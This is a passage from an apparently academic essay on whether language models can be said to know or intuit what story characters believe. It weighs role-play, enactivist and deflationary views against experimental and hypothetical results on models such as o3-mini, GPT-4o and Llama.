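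The deflationary explanation isn't always better, either. "It predicts the next token" is true whatever the model answers, so it doesn't help us predict whether the answer will reflect the fact that Anna watched through a window. "It knows what Anna thinks" predicts that it will. But deflationists can make the same prediction without mentioning knowledge, by saying that the network links characters to places and looks up the links. The two sides then agree about what the network does and disagree only about what to call it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) suggests asking which tasks a model can perform reliably instead of whether it has a mind, and treats blanket denial of understanding as the opposite mistake to naive anthropomorphism.

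In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chat assistant to an actor. They describe the network, together with the program that picks its tokens, as a simulator that can produce many characters. They consider it wrong to say the assistant itself has beliefs, though a character it plays can appear to have them. One reason to take this view seriously is that the same network can play both a shrewd detective and a fool who misreads everyone, and it isn't obvious which of the two shows what the network knows about other people.

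But an actor can recite a diagnosis without knowing medicine only because somebody else wrote the lines. A network has to produce its own lines for stories it has never seen, so something in it must determine what Anna would think. Even to play a character who is reliably wrong about Anna, it would need some way to avoid the right answer. The role-play view therefore seems to be less about whether the network works out what Anna thinks than about whether that ability should be attributed to the network or to the character.

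The answer may also differ from one conversation to the next. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning came before. So when a model reasons in writing, it can be more accurate to attribute a belief to the model in one conversation than to the model in general.

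### Knowing others by dealing with them

Some philosophers would reject the starting point of all these standards, because a system that answers questions about Anna is only a spectator. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) presents participatory sense-making, a theory that Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed in 2007. The theory belongs to enactivism, the view that thinking is something living beings do in their dealings with the world. It holds that people understand things together, in exchanges that develop their own dynamics, and that social cognition primarily *involves* others rather than being *about* them. Direct-perception accounts make the related claim that we often see a friend's annoyance in her face and movements, without having to infer a hidden state.

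This objection doesn't automatically count against language models. *Incorporating Machine-Others* considers most conversations with them closer to such an exchange than to ordinary tool use. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also holds that a model takes part in making meaning, even though it lacks intentions of its own and the autonomy of a living thing. On that view, any understanding would belong to the exchange rather than to the network, and no experiment on activations alone could find it.

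What the objection rules out depends on the role it gives interaction. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Shaun Gallagher wrote in 2010 that interaction can "influence, enable, or constitute social cognition". If it only enables social cognition, people may need to deal with others to learn about minds, but can then apply what they have learned to strangers. A network might acquire some of the same knowledge from text written by such people. If interaction always constitutes social cognition, the network has no knowledge of Anna, because nobody can interact with a character in a story. But then a human reader has none either, which is hard to accept. The 2010 claim is only that interaction constitutes social cognition in some cases, so readers, and perhaps networks, could still have knowledge of Anna.

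*Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) is sympathetic to the approach but also finds its central concepts hard to formalise or measure. One could still try a limited test. A model explains a route to a partner who keeps misunderstanding it. Halfway through, researchers replace the partner's replies with recorded ones from another conversation about the same route. A model that was keeping track of this partner's misunderstanding should stop making progress, or remark that the replies no longer fit. If models that do well on written stories don't react to the switch, the stories fail to test something that matters in conversation.

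### What "intuition" brings with it

People who answer "drawer" intuitively usually feel sure of it, and none of the tests measures whether a network has such a feeling. A probability of 99% for "drawer" measures only how strongly the network favours that word. Asking the model wouldn't help much, because people often write that they "just knew" something, and a model can learn to write the same. The deflationary argument is strongest here. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves accept that training on people's descriptions of conscious experience plausibly explains a model's reports of it.

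They also offer a way to answer the objection. Human beliefs typically come with discomfort when the evidence contradicts them, and one could treat this discomfort either as part of the definition of belief or as something that accompanies belief in people. The same choice arises over whether intuition requires a feeling of certainty. Simon defined intuition as recognition, without requiring that feeling, and Kahneman and Klein found that certainty is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. A network could therefore lack the feeling and still have what makes human intuition useful. Anyone who considers the feeling essential would need another word than "intuition" for networks, but could still ask whether a prediction is unwritten, automatic or non-symbolic.

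The word "intuitive" also suggests spontaneity, which is easier to test. People attribute mental states without being asked. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple moving shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as having goals and even emotions. Hu and colleagues point out that language models, by contrast, often need a prompt before they behave as if they had a theory of mind. Researchers could mention Anna's key in passing in a story about something else, ask a model to continue the story, and check whether Anna goes to the drawer.

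### The same results under different standards

The table lists what someone who holds each standard would attribute to a model. Three of the patterns come from experiments on actual models, and three are hypothetical.

| Pattern of results | Human answers | Human computation | Intentional stance | Herrmann and Levinstein | Deflationary view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on false beliefs, mostly wrong on true ones (o3-mini, high effort) | No theory of mind | No evidence of it | No knowledge of beliefs | No accurate state behind the answers | Text that fits a familiar plot |
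| Reasonable answers, but little agreement between settings (GPT-4o) | Undecided without human data | Not a general theory | At most, knowledge limited to each setting | Doubtful uniformity | Several habits of continuing text |
| Immediate answers to simple stories, binding found inside (Llama) | Probably yes, for such stories | Undecided | Knowledge of simple beliefs | Partial: accuracy and use, limited uniformity | A mechanism for continuing such stories |
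| *Hypothetical:* passes controls at once, binding found inside, all tasks follow the belief swap | Yes | Undecided | Knowledge of beliefs | Yes, if also coherent and uniform | A better mechanism |
| *Hypothetical:* the same, but the continuation does not follow the swap | Yes | Undecided | Knowledge of beliefs | Yes for reports, undecided for the continuation | Two mechanisms |
| *Hypothetical:* passes controls by looking up stored answers in a huge table | Yes | No | Knowledge of beliefs, as long as predictions succeed | No | Stored text |

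One hypothetical model passes the controls immediately and follows the belief swap in every task. It gets all four versions of the key story right without writing anything first. Interchange interventions show that it links Anna to the drawer and looks up that link. When researchers swap "drawer" and "box" in its J-space, its report, its answer about Ben's note and its continuation all switch to the box.

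Someone who judges the model by whether it answers as people do would say that it has theory of mind, at least for stories like this one. Someone who requires it to compute the answers as people do would withhold judgement, because the experiments don't establish that people store beliefs this way, or that the model can infer what Anna thinks from what she does. Dennett would attribute knowledge of Anna's belief, and could have done so before anyone examined the model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that the controls show the state is accurate and the swap shows the model uses it. They would still want to know whether the same state works for mislabelled bags and cancelled trains, and whether it reverses when a sentence contains "not". A deflationist could accept every result and still say that the model has an excellent mechanism for continuing stories about people who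 look for keys.

These five people disagree about whether the model *knows* what Anna thinks, but they have no reason to disagree about whether its prediction is intuitive. The prediction is unwritten, but it is symbolic and not automatic.
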